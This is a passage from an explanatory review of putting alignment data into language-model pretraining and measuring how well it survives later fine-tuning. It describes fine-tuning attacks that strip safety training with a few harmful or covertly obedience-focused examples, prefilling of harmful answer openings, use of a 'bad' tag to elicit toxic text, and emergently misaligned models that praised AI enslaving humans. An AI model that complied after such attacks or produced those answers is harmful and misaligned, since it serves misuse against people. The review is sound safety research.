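# Alignment data in pretraining as protection against later harmful fine-tuning

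## What it would mean for early training data to protect a model

Alignment pretraining means putting material about good behaviour into the text a language model first learns from, so that alignment begins early in training. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from a very large body of examples. Its alignment is how far it behaves as its developers and users intend, which includes refusing to help with serious harm and not deceiving the people it works for. Alignment research has focused on the late stages of training, but since 2023 several groups have tried moving some of the work to the earliest stage by scoring, labelling, rewriting or adding documents.

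Companies train finished models further on their own data, and anyone with a copy of an open model's weights (the numbers that define it) can train it on whatever they like. Small sets of harmful examples have been enough to remove much of the alignment that developers add late in training. Part of the appeal of alignment data in pretraining is the hope that good behaviour learned early, from far more text, would be harder to remove. This is difficult to test properly, mostly because "harder to remove" can mean several things.

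### Where alignment data can enter

In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it, across trillions of tokens. Midtraining continues this process on a smaller, better selected corpus. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has no settled character as an assistant. Post-training gives it that character. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference optimisation, it learns to favour the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and a reward signal strengthens the behaviour that scored well.

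The Allen Institute for AI released the data and settings for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, so the amount of data used at each stage is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, 100 billion of midtraining, and another 50 or 100 billion of long documents that extend how much text the model can handle at once. Supervised fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter version that answers directly used 3.4 billion tokens, roughly one for every 1,700 in pretraining. The versions that reason at length before answering used about 45 billion. Preference optimisation used between 150,000 and 260,000 pairs of answers. The stages overlap, because the midtraining mix deliberately includes instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training.

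In pretraining and midtraining, alignment data consists of documents, such as a web page with a safety label attached, a rewritten version of a toxic forum thread, or a story about an AI system that accepts being switched off. In post-training, it consists of conversations, ranked pairs and rewards.

A small share of a model's training tokens can change its behavior quite a lot, so we can't conclude from token counts alone that pretraining will outweigh later training. Xiaomi's technical report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives 30 trillion pretraining tokens for the larger of its two models. Each step of reinforcement learning then processes 2.7 to 3.7 billion tokens, about as many as the whole of Olmo 3's direct-answer fine-tuning. Thirty such steps would use some 80 to 110 billion tokens, or about 0.3% of the pretraining total. Over the course of reinforcement learning, the model's score on DeepSWE,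 a software-engineering test, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

### Dispositions and knowledge

Alignment data in pretraining is meant mainly to change a model's dispositions. A model may keep all its knowledge of bad behaviour while becoming less inclined to engage in it. For example, it could still explain how a confidence trick works but be less likely to play one on its user.

A base model can continue text in the voice of almost anybody. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the term "alignment prior". This is the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when a prompt casts it as a given character, such as an AI assistant. Early alignment data is meant to shift that distribution before post-training begins.

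How much work is left for post-training is a matter of dispute. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and later training merely brings it to the surface in a suitable format. Critics have replied that on many tasks performance keeps improving through a great deal of further training, which sits badly with the word "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace the quarrel to vague terms and offer a definition. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

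$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program may contain fine-tuning data, extra weights or just a prompt, and its length in bits measures how much information the adaptation had to add. For some tasks, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Base models could already perform strongly, but reaching their best performance took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs were enough.

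Their tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the findings concern capabilities. They avoid calling their adapted models "aligned" to prevent confusion with AI safety. Their definition still helps to state what protection would be. Suppose the task is to give misaligned answers at least half the time. Early data protects a model if it raises the complexity of that task, so that an attacker has to supply more information. Nobody can compute this complexity exactly. An experimenter who finds a working attack has shown that an attack of that size is enough, but can never show that every smaller one would fail, so any claim of durability is relative to the attacks that have been tried.

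### Three kinds of later training

Those attacks, and the accidents that resemble them, fall into kinds that test different things.

- Benign fine-tuning uses harmless data. A company trains a model on school mathematics, say, and finds that it now refuses fewer dangerous requests.
- Harmful fine-tuning pairs harmful requests with compliant answers, for instance requests for help with fraud, each with a helpful reply. The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model afterwards fulfils.
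- Narrow fine-tuning uses bad behaviour from one small domain, such as wrong medical advice given to people who asked in good faith.

Narrow fine-tuning is worth treating separately because it can make a model misaligned well beyond the task it was trained on, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asks for ordinary code and the answer consists only of code with a security hole, without comment or warning. The fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also became misaligned on subjects unrelated to programming. It asserted that AI systems should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology, and suggested hiring a killer to a user who had had enough of their husband.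 On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1.

The control experiments matter more here than the lurid answers. Models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, such as for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the spread of misalignment depends on the assistant's apparent intent in the training data as well as the content. They also found that the insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests while misbehaving elsewhere, whereas models trained to comply with harmful requests showed no comparable broad misalignment. A model could therefore withstand one of these kinds of fine-tuning but not the other, so protection against each has to be tested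 separately.

Later experiments use scoring methods similar to those of Betley and colleagues, who asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled the answers with some randomness. GPT-4o then rated each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, answers that score below 50 for coherence are excluded from the analysis, and answers that score below 30 for alignment count as misaligned. A model whose typical alignment score fell from 90 to 40 would therefore look unaffected, because 40 still counts as acceptable, and a model that became incoherent would contribute fewer answers.

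Emergent misalignment also occurs in base models, which have had no assistant training. After fine-tuning on code, Alibaba's open base model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answered every question in code, so the researchers embedded their questions in a small web application and raised the coherence cut-off to 95. In this setup, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version. The researchers advise caution about the absolute numbers, because the same string can be both an insecure line of code and a misaligned message. Still, assistant training alone cannot explain the vulnerability, so it is at least reasonable to look for a remedy in pretraining.

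Model size is a practical obstacle because pretraining experiments mostly use small models to limit cost, and a treatment's protection is hard to measure if the untreated model rarely becomes misaligned. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in the small GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning it on insecure code. Other groups have since produced emergent misalignment in open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, at rates of up to 40% after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial and sporting advice.

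### Three measures of durability

When two models go through the same fine-tuning attack, one can compare their durability by the final level of misalignment, by the change from before to after the attack, or by the amount of training needed to push each model past some threshold. These measures can rank the two models differently.

Suppose model A had alignment data in pretraining and model B did not. In this invented example, A gives misaligned answers 10% of the time before the attack, and B does so 35% of the time. After fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful examples, the rates are 60% for A and 62% for B. A is more durable if we compare final rates, though the two-point difference might be noise. A is much less durable if we compare changes, since its rate rose 50 points and B's rose 27. B had less room to get worse, but A still did worse relative to its starting point. It lost 56% of its aligned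 answers (50 of 90 points), while B lost 42% (27 of 65).

The end points leave open what happened in between. Below are two invented histories, both of which begin and end exactly as described.

| Misaligned answers, % (invented), after this many examples | 0 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 1,000 | Reaches 50% at about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History 1, model A | 10 | 20 | 32 | 44 | 52 | 60 | 750 examples |
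| History 1, model B | 35 | 46 | 54 | 58 | 60 | 62 | 300 examples |
| History 2, model A | 10 | 44 | 56 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 300 examples |
| History 2, model B | 35 | 38 | 41 | 45 | 55 | 62 | 700 examples |

In history 1, an attacker needs two and a half times as much data to bring A to the halfway mark as to bring B there. In history 2, A collapses almost immediately and B resists for longer. An experimenter who tested the models only before and after fine-tuning could not tell these histories apart.

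The right measure depends on the question. Somebody deciding whether to release a model's weights cares about the final level, because that is how the model will behave when people use it. Somebody asking whether early training makes a disposition stick will care more about the change. The number of examples needed to reach a fixed threshold indicates how much data an attack requires, but it also depends on where the model starts. B has to rise 15 points to reach 50% and A has to rise 40, so A can need more examples merely because it starts further from the threshold. Counting the examples that add a given number of points, say 25, would remove some of that advantage.

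### What a matched comparison adds

Even if a model does better on all three measures, the early timing of its alignment data may not be the reason. In the most natural experiment, researchers give one model alignment documents in pretraining and the usual post-training, give another only the post-training, and attack both. If the first model holds up better, the cause may be timing, but it may also be that the model saw more alignment data, or data closer to the test questions. The same documents might have worked equally well, or better, if the model had been trained on them a week before release.

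A matched comparison varies only the stage at which a model receives alignment data. The content and amount of that data, the later fine-tuning and the test must all stay the same, which is hard to arrange. Tice and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining. One model received synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems throughout, with 5 billion tokens of them in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. Another received only the 500 million in midtraining, and a third received the same 500 million in a short extra run after midtraining. The second and third models are nearly matched, though the extra run also replayed another 500 million tokens of older data. The first model received eleven times as much alignment text as either of the others, so any difference between it and them could result from the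 amount of text as easily as from its timing.

Comparisons between pretraining and post-training are even less exact. The synthetic documents in that study concerned deception, power-seeking and similar topics, whereas the post-training safety data mostly concerned misuse and toxicity. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch complicates direct comparison. Even if the topics matched, the format would differ, since the documents describe a trustworthy assistant while the conversations show an assistant behaving well. An experimenter can convert one format into the other or use the same documents in a late training run, but these approaches test slightly different questions.

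Even with matched data, models can start at different levels of misalignment, so a model that was safer before an attack is easily mistaken for one that resists it better. If an attack adds 25 percentage points of misalignment to any model, one that starts at 10% ends at 35%, and one that starts at 35% ends at 60%. The lower final level is well worth having, but the attack raised misalignment equally in both models. In this case, the early data lowered the starting level without making the model more resistant.

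*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found possible signs of a positive correlation between a model's alignment scores before and after narrow fine-tuning, though the scores themselves usually differed significantly. The model's internal activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could also predict its fine-grained scores afterwards. If this pattern is general, a model that starts out better aligned would tend to end up better aligned, even if its early training data did nothing to slow the damage. To show that the early data does slow the damage, an experimenter has to either bring models trained with and without it to about the same misalignment rate before the harmful fine-tuning and compare how fast they become misaligned, or continue the fine-tuning long enough to see whether the gap between them closes.

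## 2023: pretraining with human preference scores

Much of the later work on alignment in pretraining builds on an experiment with very small models. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn from bad text without learning to write it. An ordinary corpus contains insults, home addresses and sloppy code, and developers try to train models not to produce such text afterwards. Korbak and colleagues doubted that this should wait until after pretraining, because earlier studies had found that large models resist forgetting their training data, and that bigger models resist more. Deleting the bad text beforehand shrinks the supply of data, and earlier work had linked it to weaker robustness and stronger social biases. So they kept the bad text in the corpus and attached scores to it.

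### Scoring the text

The method first splits every document into segments, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. A reward function $R$ then scores each segment, with higher scores for better text. Automatic scorers stood in for human preferences on three tasks, and nobody rated the corpus by hand, despite the paper's title.

| Task | Scorer | Reward for a segment |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding toxic text | Detoxify, a classifier of offensive comments | Minus the probability that the sentence is toxic |
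| Avoiding personal information | Scrubadub, which combines pattern-matching rules with a model that recognises names and places | Minus the number of items found per character |
| Following PEP8, the style guide for Python | pycodestyle, a rule-based checker | Minus the number of violations per character |

Each model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and was trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The training data came from the Pile, a public collection of general text, for the first two tasks and from Python files on GitHub for the third. Olmo 3's pretraining used nearly 1,800 times as many tokens.

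The same scorers also graded the finished models. The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model and averaged the negative reward, which they called the misalignment score. This score covers only rudeness, leaked personal details and untidy code, not deception or compliance with harmful requests. Because the same scorer was used in training and evaluation, a model that learned to write insults Detoxify misses would be scored as polite.

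### Five training objectives

Ordinary pretraining raises the log probability of each document:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(x) = \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$, $x^i$ is the $i$-th segment of document $x$, and $x^{<i}$ is everything before it. Korbak and colleagues compared this with five objectives that also use the score.

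The simplest is filtering, which drops any document whose average reward falls at or below a threshold $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{filter}}(x) = \begin{cases} \log \pi_\theta(x) & \text{if } \text{avg}(R(x)) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model then trains on the remaining documents several times to use up its token budget. Filtering did well on alignment, but on personal information and Python style it hurt general capability more than any other method. Because filtering uses each document's average score, it may keep a long, otherwise harmless document with one vile sentence and remove a short document because of one bad line.

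Unlikelihood training keeps everything. It raises the probability of good segments and lowers the probability of each token $x^i_j$ in the bad ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}(x) = \sum_{R(x^i) > t} \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) + \alpha \sum_{R(x^i) \leq t} \sum_j \log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{\leq i}_{<j})\right)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The method worked well against toxicity but helped only slightly on the other two tasks. The toxicity model was also very bad at predicting the last word of a passage. One plausible reason is that most words in an insult are ordinary, and the penalty applies to them as well as to the offensive ones.

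Reward-weighted regression comes from reinforcement learning. It trains on every segment but gives better ones more weight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RWR}}(x) = \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i}) \exp(R(x^i)/\beta)$$

For toxicity, the reward ranges from −1 to 0, and the researchers chose $\beta = 1$. The most toxic sentence possible therefore has a weight of $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37, compared with 1 for a harmless sentence. The model still learns to imitate the toxic sentence, but less strongly.

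Advantage-weighted regression adds an extra output to the model, $V_\theta$, which predicts the reward from the text so far. The weight then depends on the advantage $A = R - V_\theta$, which is how much better the segment was than expected:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWR}}(x) = \alpha \sum_{i,j} \log \pi_\theta(x^i_j \mid x^{\leq i}_{<j}) \exp(A(x^i_j)/\beta) - (1-\alpha) \sum_{i,j} \left[V_\theta(x^i_j) - R(x^i)\right]^2$$

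Under advantage weighting, an insult in the middle of a shouting match loses less weight than an unexpected one. The model also has to learn two tasks with mostly shared parameters. Both kinds of regression lowered the misalignment score only slightly and reduced capability considerably. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the toxicity models averaged 66.0 with advantage weighting and 58.2 with reward weighting, compared with 72.1 after ordinary pretraining.

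The fifth objective, conditional training, came out best overall. It leaves the ordinary loss alone and changes the text, by putting a tag $c^i$ in front of each segment:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cond}}(x) = \log \pi_\theta(c^1, x^1, \dots, c^{|x|}, x^{|x|})$$

### Conditional training step by step

1. Score every segment with the reward function.
2. Choose a threshold. For toxicity this was very strict, at a probability of about 0.00056. For personal information and Python style it was zero, so a single detected item made a segment bad.
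3. Put a good tag before each segment that passes and a bad tag before each one that fails. The researchers left 1% of segments without a tag, which slightly improved capability.
4. Train the model to predict the next token as usual, tags included.
5. To generate text, start from the good tag and prevent the model from producing the bad one.

Take an invented forum post of three sentences, with invented scores.

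| Sentence | Probability of toxicity | Tag |
|---|---|---|
| The bus was late again. | 0.0002 | Good |
| The driver is a worthless idiot. | 0.97 | Bad |
| I have written to the company. | 0.0003 | Good |

A filter with a similar threshold would throw away the whole post. Conditional training keeps it, so the model learns what insults look like and that they come after the "bad" tag.

In his doctoral thesis, Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, treats this as Bayesian conditioning. The model approximates the distribution of internet text given that the scorer approved of it:

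$$p(x \mid \text{good}) \propto p(x)\, p(\text{good} \mid x)$$

Suppose that 3% of the sentences in a corpus are insults, and that the scorer gives the good tag to 5% of insults and 90% of harmless sentences. A model that learned this distribution perfectly would produce insults 0.17% of the time after the good tag and about 23% of the time after the bad tag, compared with 3% for an ordinary model. The default behaviour is much better, but the bad behaviour is easier to elicit. This matters little while a developer controls which tags the model sees, but someone who has the weights can supply the bad tag without any fine-tuning. Korbak lists eliciting malicious behaviour among the other uses of conditional training.

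### Alignment and capability

After ordinary pretraining, the average toxicity score was 0.0141. With conditional training it was 0.0011, about a thirteenth as high, and it was still falling when training ended. Filtering beat conditional training only on Python style. To track general capability, Korbak and colleagues measured how much each model's output distribution differed from that of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. In all three tasks, no other method beat conditional training on both the preference score and closeness to GPT-3. Every other method was beaten on both by some method in at least one task.

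Conditional training had little effect on language capability. On GLUE, the conditionally trained models averaged 71.4 for the toxicity task and 72.5 for the personal information task, while the ordinary models averaged 72.1 for both. The conditionally trained models were slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage, but their output was somewhat less varied. They scored lower than ordinary models on HumanEval, a test of writing working programs. Only filtering matched ordinary pretraining there, on the measure that allows 100 attempts per problem.

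### Learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it

The paper also tested the usual order, in which feedback comes after ordinary pretraining. Models that had finished 50% or 90% of ordinary pretraining were trained on the rest of the corpus with each of the five feedback objectives. All models saw the same text in the same order. On personal information, conditional training from the start reached a misalignment score of 0.0013. The best score was 0.0018 when feedback covered only the second half of training and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. The score for the last tenth is 1.8 times the score for feedback from the start, although the paper describes early alignment as two to three times more effective. Early feedback did better on all three tasks, most clearly on toxicity and personal information.

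Korbak and colleagues conclude that a model should learn desirable behaviour from the start, rather than learn undesirable behaviour and then try to unlearn it. A model that imitates insults over billions of tokens of pretraining learns them as part of its default behaviour, and later training has to counteract that. If the pretraining text is tagged from the beginning, the model still learns about insults but doesn't learn to write them by default.

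This is plausible, and the results fit it. But the comparison is not matched, because the model with early feedback had tags on the whole corpus and the others had them on only half or a tenth of it. The researchers write that alignment "is closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" a model receives. Late conditional training was also at a disadvantage, because adding two new tags to a trained model's vocabulary caused a notable drop in alignment and capability over the first 100 million tokens, a third of the shorter run. The late stage used only supervised fine-tuning, because the team's attempts at reinforcement learning gave results too weak to include.

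However, even the short run used a lot of feedback by the standards of the time. It gave feedback a tenth of the training budget, whereas the fine-tuning studies that the researchers cite for comparison used between 0.1% and 1.6%. The comparison strongly supports using more feedback and starting sooner, but it doesn't show that a tagged sentence does more good early in training than late.

An appendix figure comes closer to a matched comparison, but only for toxicity. One model trains with tags for 1.6 billion tokens and then continues without them. Another trains on ordinary text for 1.6 billion tokens and then continues with tags. The tagged phase is roughly the same length in both runs but comes at a different stage. The researchers plot the two curves without discussing them. Any comparison of the curves has to allow for recency, because the second model trains with tags until the end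 of the run, while the first spends the second half without them.

### What happened after pretraining

This swapped-order run is also the closest the study comes to testing durability. The later text is an ordinary sample of the Pile, which includes insults, so training on it could weaken alignment. But the text was not chosen for that purpose and is only a mild attack. The result would also depend on whether the good tag keeps its meaning after training on 1.6 billion tokens without it.

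The GLUE tests also involved further training. For each of eight language-understanding tasks, the researchers added a new classification layer and trained for up to six passes over the data. Korbak explains that this updated the whole underlying model along with the new layer. This counts as benign fine-tuning and could have shown whether toxicity returns afterward, but the researchers measured only accuracy on the tasks and did not have the fine-tuned models write text again.

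The adversarial tests did not change the models' weights. The researchers used InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, to write prompts likely to draw out bad text. They scored each prompt by the average misalignment of 512 responses, then showed InstructGPT some of the more successful prompts and asked for similar ones. They did this for ten rounds, and repeated the process ten times for each model and task. After ten rounds, the conditionally pretrained models still had misalignment scores up to ten times lower than ordinary models on toxicity and personal information. A model with early feedback took ten rounds to leak as much personal information as a model with only late feedback did after one.

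These averages look better than some of the worst cases. The most damaging prompt found for toxicity had an average score of 0.96 with the ordinary model and 0.16 with the conditionally trained one. But the conditionally trained model did worse on the most damaging prompts for personal information (0.058, against 0.036 for the ordinary model) and Python style (0.71, against 0.41). All the methods kept getting worse from round to round, with no sign of levelling off.

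None of these experiments involved harmful or narrow fine-tuning, or any other training meant to misalign the model. Korbak and colleagues used base models, which had no refusal behaviour for fine-tuning to remove. The study found a lower starting level of bad behaviour and better resistance to hostile prompts on two of the three tasks. It did not measure how much harmful training it would take to undo either.

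Korbak compares alignment methods to the layers of a wedding cake, in which pretraining with feedback supplies the prior for supervised fine-tuning, whose result becomes the prior for the next method. This is encouraging if all the later layers are good, but a Bayesian learner would update just as readily on harmful examples.

A rough calculation shows how much a better prior might help against harmful fine-tuning. It treats the average toxicity scores, 0.0141 for the ordinary model and 0.0011 for the conditionally trained one, as the models' starting probabilities of writing something toxic. If every harmful example multiplies the odds of toxic text by the same factor, an attacker would need about 1.6 times as many examples to bring the conditionally trained model to even odds, whatever the factor is. A thirteenfold reduction in toxicity would therefore give 60% more resistance, all of it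 due to the lower starting point. Neural networks may not follow Bayes' rule, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

A practical objection to fixing preferences this early is that developers change their minds about what to reward, and pretraining is expensive to repeat. The Alignment Forum summary of the work, also titled *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, includes a suggested workflow in which developers prototype with fine-tuning, then use feedback in pretraining once the reward model has been well tested.

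### Safety rewards during pretraining in 2026

Conditional training labels text that people have already written. By 2026 it was feasible for a capable model to judge the new model's own output during pretraining. Tan, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2026) tried this at Meta with a 1.4-billion-parameter model in *Self-Improving Pretraining*.

The method splits each stretch of text into a prefix and a suffix of 128 tokens. A judge then scores up to three kinds of suffix for safety and quality, namely the original, a rewritten version, and one or more generated by the model being trained. In one version of the method, the model trains on the highest-scoring suffix. In another, it is trained to favour the highest-scoring suffix over the lowest, as in preference optimisation. Early in training, the original and rewritten suffixes score highest more often because the model's own are poor. The model's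 suffixes score highest more often as it improves.

For safety, both the judge and the rewriter were fine-tuned versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The rewriter was rewarded for copying safe suffixes exactly and for making unsafe ones safe and well written. The prefix is left unchanged, even when it is unsafe, so the model practises steering away from harmful material. If entire documents were rewritten, the model would see only safe openings and lose this practice.

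In the main safety experiment, Tan and colleagues continued pretraining a Llama 2 model on web text selected for unsafe content. The average safety score over five test sets rose from 76.9 to 91.1, and scores on standard capability tests rose slightly, from 47.6 to 49.1. Ordinary training on the same text lowered the safety score slightly, to 75.5. The safety gain varied across the test sets. On continuations of unsafe web text, the score rose from 68.0 to 93.4, but on the unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of test questions for assistants, it rose only from 39.5 to 49.0. Those prompts are probably the closest of the five sets to the requests used in harmful fine-tuning.

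Training from scratch raised the safety score to 97.5, compared with 85.2 for ordinary pretraining. Most of the gain came from the rewriting, since ordinary next-token training on the rewritten suffixes alone reached 96.7. The judge added 0.8 points to the safety score, but it greatly improved the quality of the text.

A model can also score high on safety because it is broken. In one variant, the model trained on its own single attempts with no judge, collapsed into meaningless strings, and scored 99.5 for safety. Incoherence may explain why the ordinary model trained briefly from scratch scored 85.2 while the far more fluent Llama model scored 76.9. A durability test that uses such a score needs a coherence check, like the one Betley and colleagues applied.

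Tan and colleagues motivate their method by arguing that post-training isn't guaranteed to correct patterns learned in pretraining, so it is better to prevent unsafe behaviour from becoming deeply embedded in the first place. If they are right, safe behaviour might become just as deeply embedded. Their main experiments don't test this, because they evaluate the models directly after pretraining, with no assistant training or fine-tuning attack in between.

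Other groups brought reinforcement learning into pretraining in 2025, but the examples that Tan and colleagues cite mostly rewarded reasoning. Tags also remained in use. Korbak and colleagues cite PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, as evidence that tagging only a fraction of the corpus can reduce toxicity, and the harmfulness tags in SafeLM, a 2025 model, follow the same principle. Even Tan and colleagues think that tags may be the better choice in some cases. For example, a model that can switch between safe and unsafe text is more useful to a screenwriter writing a villain's dialogue than one that can't.

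## Why alignment added after pretraining proved easy to remove

Interest in aligning models during pretraining grew as researchers measured how little fine-tuning it took to undo alignment added later. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied two models that had already had extensive safety training, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned both on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, and separately on two ordinary instruction-following datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They then tested the models on 330 other harmful requests, based on uses the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

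| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful answers before → after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful answers before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The ten-example attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. On Llama 2 it took five updates to the weights. Screening the data would not have been enough to stop such attacks. Ten conversations with no harmful content, written to make the model put obedience first, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of harmful responses to 87.3%. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of the ten conversations.

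Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones in the fine-tuning data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, which was still far above the original 1.8%.

Both models are now old, but some newer models have the same weakness. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), Tian, Li and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5-Coder, on 300 harmful examples. The average attack success rate on requests for malicious code rose from 52.03% to 95.08%. These figures aren't comparable with the 2023 ones, because Tian and colleagues counted any answer rated 3 or higher as a success. The models they tested are also small and date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about the largest current systems.

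### The first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation, which is that safety training can score well by changing only how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. The researchers then forced base models, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal. The most effective opening cut harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama 2 base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to comply.

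To check whether it does so in practice, the researchers compared aligned models with their base versions at each position in a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $v$ runs over every possible next token. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment, and the usual training methods make it likely. People who write example answers rarely start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so the reward signal cannot correct the model's behavior there.

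Fine-tuning attacks also changed the first tokens most. With 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning on harmless data showed a similar pattern. On Samsum, a dataset of dialogue summaries, the rate reached 22.1% in the first ten steps and only 25.5% after more than 600. One likely reason is that chat models also open harmless answers with stock phrases, which Samsum's answers lack. Fine-tuning therefore has to change the model's opening tokens a lot, which may disturb refusals as well.

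If the opening matters so much, protecting it during fine-tuning should protect safety. The researchers tried this by multiplying each token's gradient by a weight:

$$w_t = 2\sigma\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

In this formula, $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the training answer, $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The two models start identical, so the weight starts at 1. As fine-tuning makes a token more likely than it was under the original model, the weight falls towards 0 and learning at that position slows down. A larger $\beta_t$ makes the weight fall sooner. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

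After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with this protection and 88.9% without it. Using a value of 0.1 at every position left the rate at 86.2%. Using 2 at every position lowered it to 0.5%, but the model learned less from harmless data. The loss was small for writing database queries, larger for summarising dialogues, and largest for school mathematics, where the model solved 2.1% of the test problems, compared with 41.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

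They also tried to make the alignment extend further into an answer, by training the chat model on 256 harmful requests to refuse even after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When an attacker supplied the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the original model continued harmfully 57.0% of the time and the retrained one 4.5%. The retrained model also lost less safety under benign fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning still broke its alignment, although the attack success rate was lower than the original model's in several cases. So alignment that extends further into an answer is not necessarily hard to remove by fine-tuning.

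Later work suggests that how shallow alignment is depends on the training recipe. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference optimisation with a staged version. On average across three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a response 2.7 times as strongly as the standard one. Models may also recognise harm well into an answer even as they continue writing it. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers took the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, inserted it partway through an answer, and read the model's internal state at that point. The later they inserted the marker, the more easily they could tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

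Tian and colleagues found a similar gap between what models know and how they tend to act. After harmful fine-tuning, the models complied with nearly all harmful requests, but a simple classifier could still use their internal states to separate harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly. A refusal at the start also didn't guarantee a safe answer. One fine-tuned model had at least a 90% probability of opening with a refusal on 32 requests, but it went on to produce harmful content for 22 of them.

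### Elasticity

A possible, more general explanation is that fine-tuned models drift back towards what they learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this elasticity and tries to derive it from a theory of data compression.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. If the model gives the next token a probability of $p$, an efficient code uses $-\log_2 p$ bits to record it, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/8 takes 3. The compression rate $\gamma$ of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length, so a lower rate means better prediction.

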